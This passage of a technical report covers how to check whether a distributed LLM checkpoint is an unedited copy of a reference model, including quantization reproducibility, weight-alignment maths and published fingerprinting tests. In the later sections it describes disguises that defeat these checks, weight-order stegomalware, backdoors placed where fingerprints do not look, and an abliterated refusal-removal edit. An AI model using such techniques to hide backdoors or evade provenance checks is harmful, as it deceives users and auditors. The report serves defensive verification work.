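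The other setting was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation. The merged operation rounds once instead of twice, which can change the scale that the search picks for a group. Even with both settings, seven of the eight files matched on a PC processor but only five matched on an ARM processor. Two of the ARM failures came from groups of zeros that had different codes but the same value. One file matched on neither machine. It came from an older llama.cpp release that tailors its code to the processor it is compiled on, and none of six configurations reproduced it.

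Calibration is harder to repeat. Liu and Tsai recomputed a file of calibration statistics from the same text with the same release, and none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. AWQ's scales, GPTQ's column order and learned rotations also depend on calibration or training, so they may be just as sensitive, though Liu and Tsai didn't test AWQ or GPTQ.

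If the publisher kept no record, the checker has to infer T from the two sets of weights.

### What a publisher could record

To let others check a release, a publisher should record the hash of the source weights, the tool's version and build settings, the recipe, and the format of every tensor. This record takes only a few kilobytes of text, but publishers rarely provide it. Of the 198 model pages that Liu and Tsai examined, 19 named the llama.cpp release and none gave the compiler setting, for which GGUF has no standard field.

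The transformation itself takes more space. For Llama 3 8B, with 32-bit numbers where a single bit won't do, the sizes are:

| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Signs of a random Hadamard R1 | 512 bytes |
| Learned R1 | 67 MB |
| Learned R2, one per layer | 2.1 MB |
| Scales between norms and matrices | 1.0 MB |
| Scales between U and D | 1.8 MB |
| Column order for every matrix in the layers | 5.0 MB |

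Even with learned rotations, the total is under 2% of the 4 GB that the weights occupy at four bits each. Saving a learned rotation also means the checker doesn't have to compute it again. In *Activation Denoising* (2026), learning a rotation took from 36 minutes for a 1-billion-parameter model to 122 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, and each model and bit width needed a separate one. For random rotations, saving the signs is safer than saving the seed, because another version of the software might draw different signs from the same seed.

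Publishers should also release the calibration statistics or the text used to compute them. The statistics are enough to replay the quantization and may be easier to share if the text is private. They show what the publisher used, but not whether someone chose the calibration data to steer the rounding.

Turning off the merged operation makes llama.cpp's output the same on different machines, with very little effect on perplexity. One model's perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a change Liu and Tsai couldn't distinguish from zero. llama.cpp didn't turn the operation off by default, and a proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

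Some methods, such as GaugeQuant, also train the weights, so the original release and a rotation aren't enough to recover them. The publisher would also have to release the unrounded trained weights, which add 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The checker would still have to compare those weights with the reference.

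## Finding an unknown permutation, scaling or rotation

The difficulty of working out T without a record depends on how T changed the weights. A reordering leaves every number intact, so the checker can find each row by exact match. If the converter also rounded the weights, the checker has to look for the closest row instead. A rotation of the residual stream changes nearly every number, so the checker needs some rows whose identity is already known, and it can get these from the embedding.

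All of this comes after the checker has reversed the layout changes and decoded any quantized weights.

### Reordered weights with their bits intact

If a converter has reordered both the rows and the columns of a matrix, the checker can't look up a candidate row in the reference directly, because the row's entries are in a different order. Sorting the entries within each row solves this by giving a key that doesn't depend on column order. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, use such keys in a method for hiding data in the order of a model's weights. The keys let the recipient rebuild a standard row order without the original model.

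| Row | Reference | Key | Candidate | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 6 | 1 2 6 |
| 1 | 5 1 4 | 1 4 5 | 2 3 1 | 1 2 3 |
| 2 | 2 6 1 | 1 2 6 | 4 5 1 | 1 4 5 |

In this example, the keys pair the candidate's rows 0, 1 and 2 with the reference's rows 2, 0 and 1. Once the candidate's rows are in the reference's order, its columns are (2, 4, 1), (3, 5, 2) and (1, 1, 6). These are the reference's columns 2, 0 and 1, so the checker now has both permutations.

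G in one layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 rows of 4,096 entries. Sorting the entries within every row takes roughly 700 million comparisons, or a few seconds of computation. The checker can then hash each sorted row and look up the hashes in a table, which avoids comparing every pair of rows. If the converter may also have flipped signs, the checker can sort absolute values and read off the signs after matching the columns.

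The method can't tell two rows apart if they have the same key. Wood and Stringer also need distinct rows, and regard the chance of duplicates as negligible in practice. That is reasonable for 16-bit weights, but not for a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. A key then shows only how many of each value a row contains. With 4,096 entries there are about 8.4 million possible keys, so 14,336 rows would produce about a dozen duplicate pairs even if all keys were equally likely. Real rows would share keys far more often because their counts are similar. The checker can break most ties by joining the keys of a neuron's row in G, its row in U and its column in D. If two neurons have identical weights in all three matrices, either order is correct.

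A changed weight also changes its row's key. This does little harm if someone edited only a few rows, because the other rows still determine the column order. The edited rows remain unpaired in both checkpoints, so the checker can see where to look. Exact keys don't work on a quantized copy, because rounding changes nearly every row.

The checker can usually find the order of the residual stream more simply, by looking up whole columns of E. Each row of E belongs to a known token, so the entries of each column are already in a known order and don't need sorting. In Llama 3 8B, the resulting permutation must fit all 291 tensors. Once the stream is back in order, the checker can match the rows of G directly. Sorted keys are still useful if the candidate has new embeddings or a different vocabulary.

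### Rows that match only approximately

If the values have changed slightly, the checker can measure how similar each reference row is to each candidate row, then pair each reference row with a different candidate row so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This is known as the linear assignment problem.

Matching rows one at a time, each to its most similar remaining candidate, doesn't always maximize the total similarity. Suppose row 0 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two candidates, and row 1 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1 to the same two. Matching row 0 to the first candidate leaves only the second for row 1, so the total is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. The opposite pairing has a total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65.

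*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses linear assignment to test whether two models come from a common ancestor. Its matching routine scores each pair of rows by cosine similarity, which ignores row length, so multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't affect the match. For negative factors, the checker can use the absolute values of the similarities. Exact assignment algorithms take time proportional to the cube of the number of rows in the worst case, or about 3 trillion steps for 14,336 rows. The checker can skip this computation if every row has a different highest-scoring match. That pairing is already optimal, because no total can exceed the sum of the row maxima.

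The shortcut should nearly always work for two copies of one model. If rounding adds an error of about 10% of a typical weight's size, a row and its true partner have a cosine similarity of about 0.995, while two unrelated rows of 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value.

Collier and Dalalyan (2013), in *Minimax rates in permutation estimation for feature matching*, give a precise guarantee. They had computer vision in mind, where a program matches points in two pictures of the same scene, but the mathematics is the same. Suppose there are m vectors of length d, and each of the two sets contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ in every entry. Then both the one-at-a-time method and linear assignment on squared distances recover the entire permutation with probability at least 1 − δ if every two distinct vectors are at least this far apart:

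**4τ · max{ √(4 ln(8m²/δ)), (4d ln(4m²/δ))^¼ }**

For the rows of G in Llama 3 8B and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 101τ. If w is the typical size of a weight, two unrelated rows are about √(2d)·w, or 90.5w, apart, so the guarantee would hold even for noise almost nine-tenths as large as the weights. If τ is 0.1w, the two closest rows only need to be 10.1w apart, about 11% of the usual distance. Collier and Dalalyan also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

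Rounding errors aren't Gaussian, and they are larger in rows with larger scales. If the noise varies from row to row, Collier and Dalalyan recommend minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the squared distances. This is still a linear assignment problem, and the checker can solve it without knowing the noise levels. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberately chosen edits, but the margin is so wide that a small edit has little chance of causing a mismatch unless the model contains nearly identical rows.

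### Why Git Re-Basin faced a harder problem

Much of the work on matching weights began as a way to find out whether two networks trained separately from different random starting points had learned the same thing, with their neurons in a different order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wanted to reorder one network's neurons so that averaging the two networks' weights would give a working network.

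They considered networks in which each layer feeds the next. Let Wₗ be the matrix of layer l in the first network, W′ₗ the matrix in the second, and Pₗ the permutation that the method applies to the outputs of layer l in the second network. The method starts with every Pₗ equal to the identity. It then visits the layers in random order and replaces Pₗ by the solution of the linear assignment problem for this table:

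**Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ (W′ₗ)ᵀ + (Wₗ₊₁)ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ W′ₗ₊₁**

The entry in row a and column b measures how well neuron a of the first network matches neuron b of the second. The first term compares the two neurons' incoming weights, using the current order of the previous layer's neurons, and the second compares their outgoing weights, using the current order of the next layer's neurons. The sweeps continue until no permutation changes. They always terminate, and in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments they took from seconds to a few minutes.

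The final set of permutations may not be the best one, because each layer's table depends on its neighbors' permutations and an early mistake can lead to others. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, and that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a constant factor of the best.

*DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) runs the method for 100 iterations to put the neurons of small networks into a common order before training a model to generate new weights. For vision transformers, it uses TransFusion, a later method that also matches attention heads, but runs only 10 iterations because TransFusion is slower.

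Two copies of one language model are much easier to match, for reasons the hardness proof doesn't cover. Each row in one copy has an identical or nearly identical row in the other, whereas separately trained networks have no true permutation, only one that fits less badly than the others. Sorted keys also let the checker match the rows of a matrix before matching its columns.

The problem is even easier for transformers because every feed-forward block reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so two layers' neurons are never directly connected. Once the order of the residual stream's dimensions is known, matching each layer's neurons is a separate linear assignment problem. Mistakes can't spread from one layer to the next, and repeated sweeps are unnecessary.

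### Recovering a rotation from the embeddings

After a rotation of the stream, the candidate's embedding is E′ = EΩᵀ, perhaps with small errors. Hardly any individual weight survives, but row 500 still belongs to token 500. The checker therefore has a long list of vectors before and after the same rotation, and wants the orthogonal matrix X that makes

**‖E′ − EXᵀ‖²**

as small as possible. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since X doesn't change the norm of E, the expression equals ‖E′‖² + ‖E‖² − 2 tr(XEᵀE′), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on X, so the checker has to maximize tr(XEᵀE′).

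The singular value decomposition gives the answer. It writes E′ᵀE as AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ that are never negative. Then EᵀE′ is BΣAᵀ, and

**tr(XBΣAᵀ) = tr(YΣ), with Y = AᵀXB**

This is the sum of σᵢYᵢᵢ over all i. Y is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Y is the identity. That gives

**X = ABᵀ**

For an exact copy, X is the true rotation Ω. In that case, E′ᵀE = ΩEᵀE. Since EᵀE is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, it can be written as BΣBᵀ, so A = ΩB and X = ΩBBᵀ = Ω.

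Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a quarter turn changes them to (0, 2) and (−1, 0). E′ᵀE has the rows (0, −1) and (4, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the matrix of the same quarter turn.

The solution is unique if E′ᵀE has full rank, which requires at least as many tokens as stream coordinates. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 coordinates. If the candidate's vocabulary has changed, Zhang and Goldstein use only the tokens that both models share. They prove that multiplying the whole embedding by a positive number doesn't change X, so the checker can find such a factor separately by comparing norms. They warn that singular values close to zero make the computed rotation unreliable.

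The surplus of tokens also helps if someone has edited the embedding. A large change to a few tokens' rows would pull X slightly away from Ω and leave small errors in every tensor. To avoid this, the checker can fit X on half the tokens, test it on the other half, drop rows with unusually large errors, and fit again. The dropped rows are worth inspecting, since an attacker might well change the embedding of a trigger word.

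### Testing whether the rotation is a permutation

A permutation matrix is orthogonal, so the Procrustes solution will also find a reordered stream. But if T was only a permutation, the checker should use that permutation rather than the computed X. Reordering avoids the rounding errors that multiplying by X would introduce everywhere, so an exact match is possible.

Zhang and Goldstein include a test for this in MDIR (Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction), their method for detecting whether one model's weights derive from another's. After computing X, MDIR uses linear assignment to find the permutation matrix P with the largest t = tr(PXᵀ). If X is exactly a permutation, then P = X and t = d. If the models are unrelated, X behaves like a random orthogonal matrix, and the chance that the best of all d! permutations reaches t is at most about

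**d! · exp(−t²/2)**

If this number is below a chosen threshold, MDIR replaces X by P. Otherwise it keeps X as a general rotation. In both cases it then uses the result to compare the remaining matrices.

The test is very sensitive. For d = 4,096, the bound falls below 1 at a trace of about 245, which is 6% of the maximum. That helps detect related models, but a significant result doesn't show that the rotation was a permutation. If a converter rotated every pair of stream coordinates by 10 degrees, the best permutation would be the identity, with a highly significant trace of 0.985d. Yet using the identity would leave a difference in E equal to 17% of its norm. The distance between P and X is √(2(d − t)), so a checker should accept P only if t is very close to d, then confirm the choice by subtracting the reordered tensors.

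Sign changes cause a related problem. As Sweeney showed, a converter that leaves the norm gains in place can still flip the signs of any stream coordinates. Each flip puts a −1 in X, but only positive entries raise the score in MDIR's formula. If a converter flipped half of the 4,096 signs without moving any coordinates, the best permutation would keep the 2,048 unflipped coordinates in place and shuffle the flipped ones among themselves. Its trace of 2,048 is far above the threshold, so MDIR as printed would correctly report that the models are related but replace a correct X with a wrong permutation. Running the assignment on the absolute values of X's entries, then copying the signs of the matched entries into the result, avoids this.

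### Working through the layers

A checker can use the steps below, which start by undoing the rotation because it affects every layer. Each transformation that remains affects only one layer.

The checker can fold the norm gains into the next matrices in both checkpoints and compare W diag(g) with W′ diag(g′). This cancels α, the factors that a converter may have moved between a norm and those matrices, so the checker does not need to find them. If the stream has been rotated, the second product equals the first times Ωᵀ. The unembedding is a good first test when it is separate from the embedding. The checker fitted X using E alone, so if X also aligns Z, that is independent evidence that the rotation is right.

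Matching attention heads by comparing the rows of V directly can fail because a converter may have mixed the rows within each head. Tran and colleagues therefore compare two products in which this mixing cancels. For query head a in group i, these are the value-output product OₐVᵢ and the query-key product KᵢᵀQₐ. For each possible pair of heads, they add the squared distance between the value-output products to the squared distance between the query-key products. Linear assignment then finds the pairing with the smallest total.

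With Llama 3 8B's 32 query heads, the assignment is trivial, but each product has 16.8 million entries. The checker can compute the distances from inner products without forming the full products. The inner product of OₐVᵢ and O′ₐV′ᵢ equals tr((OₐᵀO′ₐ)(V′ᵢVᵢᵀ)), where both factors in parentheses are 128 × 128 matrices. Under grouped-query attention, the checker must also confirm that query heads that share a group in the reference also share one in the candidate.

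Tran and colleagues subtract the mean of each row of the query-key product before comparing heads, because adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change its attention weights. But for a model with RMSNorm, this subtraction can remove a part of the product that does affect attention. The subtraction may be harmless when used to pair heads, but it shouldn't be used in the final comparison.

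**Values and outputs.** Once the heads are paired, the checker has to find M in V′ = MV and O′ = OM⁻¹. Zhang and Goldstein fit an orthogonal matrix here, which fails if M stretches some directions, and they leave the general case to future work. Tran and colleagues, who align separately trained models, start with an orthogonal fit and improve it by gradient descent. For two copies of the same model, though, ordinary least squares is enough:

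**M = V′Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹**

This works whenever the rows of V are linearly independent. The checker then tests whether O′M equals O for every query head that uses these values. If both matrices contain rounding error, the checker can solve V′ = MV and O′M = O together by least squares, since both are linear in M. Tran and colleagues treat each bias as an extra input coordinate of its matrix, which also works here.

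**Queries and keys.** RoPE allows only a rotation and a scaling of each coordinate pair, so the problem splits into c/2 small ones. Tran and colleagues reduce each to a search over a single number. In a copy, the checker can treat the two query rows of a pair as the real and imaginary parts of a complex vector q. Then q′ = zq for some complex number z, and the least-squares estimate is

**z = q\*q′ / q\*q**

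where q\* is the conjugate transpose of q. The key rows provide the test: multiplying k′ by the conjugate of z must give k. Under grouped-query attention, the same z has to work for all the query heads in the group.

The query-key products used to pair the heads can't replace this step, because they describe attention only at distance zero. With RoPE, some changes to the weights leave these products the same but alter attention at other distances, so heads with matching products may not be equivalent.

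**Neurons.** The checker should match neurons by their rows in G, because SiLU prevents a converter from rescaling those rows. It can then compare the matched rows of U to find the factor a by which the converter multiplied each neuron, and check that the columns of D are scaled by 1/a. Zhang and Goldstein instead compute orthogonal factors for matrices with one row and one column per neuron. They note that this takes a lot of computation, and suggest using U alone if the noise is low enough. Comparing rows directly is simpler because the stream is already aligned.

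Neurons can also be matched without knowing the rotation, because a neuron's gate value, its entry in Gu, is the same whatever coordinates the stream uses. Zhu and colleagues run both models on the same text, record every neuron's gate values, and match neurons with similar values. This requires running the models, but it is a useful check if the embedding is missing or badly damaged.

### One transformation for each shared index

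Every row or column of a tensor has an index, such as a neuron's number or a stream coordinate, and the same index usually appears in several tensors. The transformation belongs to the index. A checker must therefore apply one transformation to all the tensors that share it:

| Index | Where it appears | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Rows of E and Z | Nothing, if the tokenizer is the same |
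| Stream coordinate | Columns of E, Q, K, V, G, U and Z, rows of O and D, norm gains | One orthogonal matrix for the whole model, or one signed permutation if unequal gains stay in place |
| Neuron in one layer | Rows of G and U, columns of D | One permutation, with inverse scales in U and D |
| Group of heads in one layer | Row blocks of Q, K and V, column blocks of O | One permutation of whole groups |
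| Query head within a group | Row blocks of Q, column blocks of O | One permutation |
| Coordinate within a value head | Rows of V, columns of O | One invertible matrix |
| RoPE pair within a group | Rows of Q and K | One rotation, with inverse scales in Q and K |

Matching each tensor separately can make a damaged model look like a perfect copy, as with the half-swapped network. Suppose a transformer's feed-forward block has two neurons, G has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), U has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and D is (5, 1). To keep the numbers whole, suppose also that s leaves positive numbers unchanged. On the input (1, 2), the gate values are 1 and 2 and the up values are 2 and 6, so the output is 5·1·2 + 1·2·6 = 22.

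Now someone swaps the two rows of G and leaves U and D alone. The gate values become 2 and 1, and the output is 5·2·2 + 1·1·6 = 26. A program that sorts the rows of each matrix separately would find the same rows in G and no change in U or D. It would therefore report an exact match:

| Candidate | Each tensor sorted separately | One order for G, U and D | Output at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Match | Match | 22 |
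| Neurons swapped in G, U and D | Match | Match | 22 |
| Rows swapped in G only | Match | No match | 26 |

Zhu and colleagues conjecture that reordering the rows of G generally preserves the output only if the rows of U are reordered in the same way. Their test for related models builds on this by matching the gate values and the up values separately, then measuring how well the two orders agree with Spearman's rank correlation. This works well for detecting a common origin, but checking for equivalence requires identical orders. In a block with 14,336 neurons, swapping only the first and last rows of G would still leave a correlation of 0.9992. Swapping two neighboring rows would lower it by only about four parts in a trillion.

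The same caution applies to MDIR, which fits separate transformations for Q, K, V and U in each layer. This works for tracing where weights came from, since unrelated models rarely fit well even with the extra freedom. But it can't show that the matrices still work together. For example, separate fits for Q and K could undo two different rotations, even though those rotations don't cancel in the attention scores.

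### Checking a proposed transformation

The search for T can use any heuristic, because the check doesn't depend on how T was found. The checker applies the proposed T to the reference, once for each shared index, and subtracts the candidate. If T uses only changes from the proven list and the difference is exactly zero, the two models compute the same function in exact arithmetic, provided that their configurations and the programs that run them also match. The assignment need not be optimal or unique.

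A failed match is weaker evidence, because the search may have gone wrong at a duplicate row or the converter may have used one of the special changes that depend on particular weights. Rotations and most rescalings also leave rounding errors in the stored numbers, so even a correct T usually gives a small difference instead of zero.

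## Experiments with deliberately disguised weights

The best way to test a search for T is to apply a known T and see whether the method can handle it. Most researchers who have done this wanted to help model owners recognize stolen copies, so they usually tested whether two models are related, which is easier to determine than whether one is an unedited copy of the other.

### Marked copies of LLaMA

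To test their scheme for tracing leaks, Fernandez and colleagues marked copies of LLaMA. For each part of a layer that can carry a mark, the owner lists 256 transformations and applies one, and the choice encodes one byte. Reordering heads and neurons stores two bytes per layer, rescaling the norm gains stores two more, and rotating the query-key pairs stores one. That makes five bytes per layer, or 160 bytes across the 32 layers of LLaMA 7B.

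To read a byte back, the owner applies all 256 transformations to the original matrix and picks the result closest to the matrix in the leaked copy. Fernandez and colleagues damaged marked copies in four ways and counted the bytes they could still read:

| Transformation | Added noise | 3-bit quantization | Half the weights set to zero | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
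| Scaling | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Query-key rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

The main figures come from a shortcut that compares only 100 rows of each matrix and takes less than a minute for each type of transformation. The figures in parentheses come from comparing the full matrices, which takes about 20 minutes. The shortcut therefore causes nearly all the errors. These errors matter little, because the chance of guessing half of 64 bytes correctly is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The mark was still readable after adding noise with a standard deviation of 1. LLaMA's weights are typically a few hundredths, so the noisy copy could hardly have worked as a language model. The fine-tuning result is less certain because it comes from a single copy, while the other results are averages over 100.

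These results show that the right transformation is easy to recognize even in badly damaged weights. The owner only had to choose among 256 known candidates, so the results don't show that the transformation is easy to find without such a list.

Fernandez and colleagues admit that a recipient who knows the method can overwrite the mark by applying new transformations, which don't affect the model's output. The owner could then still recognize the model as an unauthorized copy but couldn't tell who had leaked it.

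### How direct comparison fails

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, reordered the columns of the weight matrices in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B. They then flattened each model's weights into one vector and computed its cosine similarity to the original model's vector. The result was 0.0000 for all three models. Multiplying the weights by 0.8 instead left the similarity at 0.9989 or higher, because a common factor doesn't affect cosine similarity.

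A partial disguise gives a less extreme result. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure on two disguised copies of Llama 2 7B. The similarity fell to 0.39 when they shuffled the feed-forward neurons and to 0.60 when they rotated and rescaled the attention matrices. The first figure is about as expected, since the feed-forward matrices hold 64% of this model's parameters and the shuffle left the other 36% in place. An exact copy can therefore show a middling similarity when only some of its tensors have been rearranged.

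In the REEF experiment, the permutation apparently didn't carry through the whole model. The measured similarity of the models' outputs also fell to zero, which shouldn't happen if a permutation preserves the function. Direct comparison of the weights would have failed even with a correct permutation, but the experiment is poor evidence about methods that depend on the tensors still working together.

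REEF itself compares activations instead of weights. It runs both models on the same texts and measures whether the same pairs of texts have similar activations in both. It scored 1.0000 on every permuted and rescaled model. The paper proves that reordering the activations or multiplying them all by one factor can't change the score, so this result was guaranteed.

### Aligning the weights before comparing them

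Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes much more thoroughly. They reordered and rotated the residual stream, reordered the neurons, rotated the queries and keys, replaced the norm gains, and rescaled the feed-forward matrices. Their simpler tests, which rely on related models having their neurons in the same order, detected no relationship.

Zhu and colleagues' matched test pairs the neurons by gate values and again by up values, then checks whether the two pairings agree. For all three disguised models, the result was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that 64-bit floating-point arithmetic represents at full precision. They treat this result like a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance. They have no proof that it is one, but across 141 pairs of unrelated models the results were spread almost evenly between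 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

Another experiment tested whether similar training could cause a false alarm. It compared two models with the OLMo 7B architecture, trained on the same data but in a different order and from different random starting weights. At four points in training, the matched test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last would count as significant at the usual 5% level, so a checker should use a much stricter threshold. Such a threshold would still detect real copies, which give p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

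Since nobody can list every possible disguise, Zhu and colleagues also replaced whole feed-forward blocks in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B. For each of the 32 layers separately, they trained a new block from random weights to imitate the old block's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding block in Llama 2. Thirty results were below 10⁻³²⁰. The weakest, about 10⁻²⁶, came from layer 31, where the imitation error was also nearly 200 times as large as in any other layer. Training a new block to imitate the old one apparently produces similar neurons, so replacing the weights didn't hide where the block came from.

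MDIR, the method of Zhang and Goldstein, starts by fitting a rotation between the two embeddings. To see how much noise the fit could tolerate, they added noise to the undisguised embedding of Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the noise relative to the size of a typical weight. The trace would be 100% for a perfect fit, and the last column is derived from the trace. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25% and the original model scores 54.1%.

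| Noise | Trace, share of maximum | Cosine similarity of weights | MMLU score | Error in fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.995 | 53.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.958 | 51.3% | 3.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.2% | 0.707 | 26.0% | 12% |
| 3.0 | 93.1% | 0.316 | 24.9% | 37% |

Adding this kind of noise makes the model useless long before it makes the relationship hard to detect. The same should hold for a rotated copy, because rotating the noise doesn't change its statistics.

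The last column matters more to someone looking for an edit. If T was a permutation, the checker can replace the fitted matrix with the exact permutation, which removes the error. If T was a general rotation, even the smallest noise in the table leaves an error of about 1.2%, which would carry over into every tensor the checker rotates back. Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the weights by a tenth of that or less, so the checker would have to improve the fit using other matrices before a small edit became visible.

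Zhang and Goldstein's other test removes the embedding altogether. They took Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose residual stream has 896 coordinates, and replaced its embedding with zeros and its vocabulary with that of another model. They then continued training and compared the embeddings of the tokens that both vocabularies contained:

| Training tokens | Trace | p-value | Coordinates matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
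| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The new embedding came to resemble the old one because the other weights were inherited and still depended on each coordinate keeping its old meaning. With 896 coordinates, a trace becomes significant at about 102, so the first result fell just short of significance.

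Even at the end, the trace was only 36% of its maximum. The fitted matrix was useless as a rotation because its error was larger than its norm. The method still matched every coordinate because it only had to choose the best permutation. If someone had also rotated the stream, there would have been no permutation to find, and the embeddings alone couldn't have given a usable alignment.

Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR can handle scaling combined with permutation but may miss other combinations of transformations. They also warn that an insignificant result on the embeddings doesn't rule out a relationship, since someone may have applied a general rotation. After such a result, they compare the layers.

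When alignment works, it pairs the rows and columns of the two checkpoints, and subtracting the paired tensors shows where an edit is. But the search only covers transformations its designers thought of, so any other harmless change looks like a real difference.

### Comparing quantities that don't change

Some methods avoid the search by computing quantities from each model that a disguise shouldn't affect. HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, multiplies weight matrices together so that the transformations cancel. One of its products is

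**E Qᵀ K Eᵀ**

where each entry relates one token's query to another token's key. If a converter inserts an invertible matrix between Q and K, it cancels in QᵀK. If the converter rotates the stream, E becomes EΩᵀ and Q becomes QΩᵀ, so EQᵀ becomes EΩᵀΩQᵀ, which is EQᵀ again. The same happens with K. HuRef therefore needs no matching, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests it gave ordinary fine-tunes of Llama 2 scores close to 1.

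The formula leaves out the norm gains, however, and Zhu and colleagues show that rotating the stream while changing the gains defeats it. They compared several models with Llama 2 7B:

| Model | HuRef's three scores | Matched test |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| LLaMA 7B, trained independently | 0.09, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 7B, disguised | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
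| Vicuna 7B, disguised | 0.16, 0.09, 0.10 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

By HuRef's scores, a disguised copy of Llama 2 looks no more closely related to Llama 2 than an independent model does.

The checker can avoid this particular failure by folding the gains into Q and K first. The product then becomes E diag(g) Qᵀ K diag(g) Eᵀ, which stays the same when someone rotates the stream and changes the gains together.

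In the REEF tests, HuRef's score fell to 0.19 for the permuted Llama 2 but stayed above 0.98 for Mistral and Qwen, although the paper's text describes a large drop in general. Those permutations seem to have broken the models, so the low score for Llama 2 is weak evidence about HuRef.

HuRef's score also depends on which tokens the checker uses. According to Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), an accuser can choose tokens that make two unrelated models look similar. Their method, SELF, uses no tokens. It takes the 256 largest singular values of QᵀK and the 256 largest eigenvalues of QKᵀ from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in all, and adds up the differences between two models. Inserting an invertible matrix M between Q and K turns QKᵀ into MQKᵀM⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

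Zhang, Xu and Zheng tested SELF on OPT-1.3B, which doesn't use RoPE, so any invertible matrix can be inserted between its queries and keys. They permuted the stream in one test and inserted random matrices in the first eight layers in another. The entries of Q changed by a total of 2.7 million in the first test and 4.8 million in the second, while no logit moved by more than 0.0003. The fingerprints differed from the original's by at most 0.026, far below the distance of 24 under which SELF treats two models as related.

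They also trained Llama 2 7B specifically to change its fingerprint. The distance stayed below 17 even after the model's predictions had become much worse, which is good evidence that training does not evade the fingerprint. But none of the reported tests changed the norm gains independently of the rest of the model, and SELF's formulas leave out the gains just as HuRef's do. The disguise that defeated HuRef should therefore change SELF's singular values too, unless the checker folds the gains into the weights first.

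GhostSpec, Wang and colleagues' method, uses the singular values of QᵀK and OV in every layer, and matches up layers when the two models have different numbers of them. Both of its versions gave the disguised copies of Llama 2 their highest possible scores, 0.976 and 1.000. The copy with rotated and rescaled attention matrices tested the method, but the copy with shuffled neurons did not, because GhostSpec doesn't use the feed-forward matrices and changing them can't affect its score. GhostSpec also leaves out the norm gains.

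GhostSpec's accuracy figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize its score on the same 55 pairs of models they tested it on. They report F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973, where 1 is perfect and both missed relatives and false alarms lower the score. One version also gave OPT-6.7B a similarity of 0.50 to Llama 2, although the two are unrelated and other unrelated models scored close to zero.

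These scores are useful for a first look because a checker can compute them without knowing how someone disguised the weights, as long as the formula cancels the effect of the disguise. A separate score for each layer might also suggest which layer to examine, but it can't identify which weights changed, because each singular value depends on the whole matrix.

### Related models and edited models

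None of these experiments tested whether a method could find a small edit planted in a disguised model. Such a test would need pairs of copies with the same disguise, one clean and one with a few altered weights, as in Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2. In the published tests, a method scores well if it ignores the changes that a derived model normally has, and a small malicious edit may look like one of those changes.

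For methods based on singular values, this follows from Weyl's inequality, under which adding a matrix Δ to another matrix can't move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of Δ. Zhang, Xu and Zheng cite this bound as an advantage because it makes the fingerprint stable under fine-tuning. It also guarantees that a small enough edit to QᵀK will barely change its singular values.

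Some edits don't change the fingerprint. For Llama 2 7B, SELF uses about 4% of the weights, so a backdoor in the other 96% has no effect on the score. The paper's results appear to include an example. An "abliterated" version of Qwen2.5 7B, edited to stop it from refusing requests, has a distance of 0.6330 from the base model. This is exactly the same as the distance for the ordinary Instruct version, most likely because the edit didn't change Q and K in the first eight layers.

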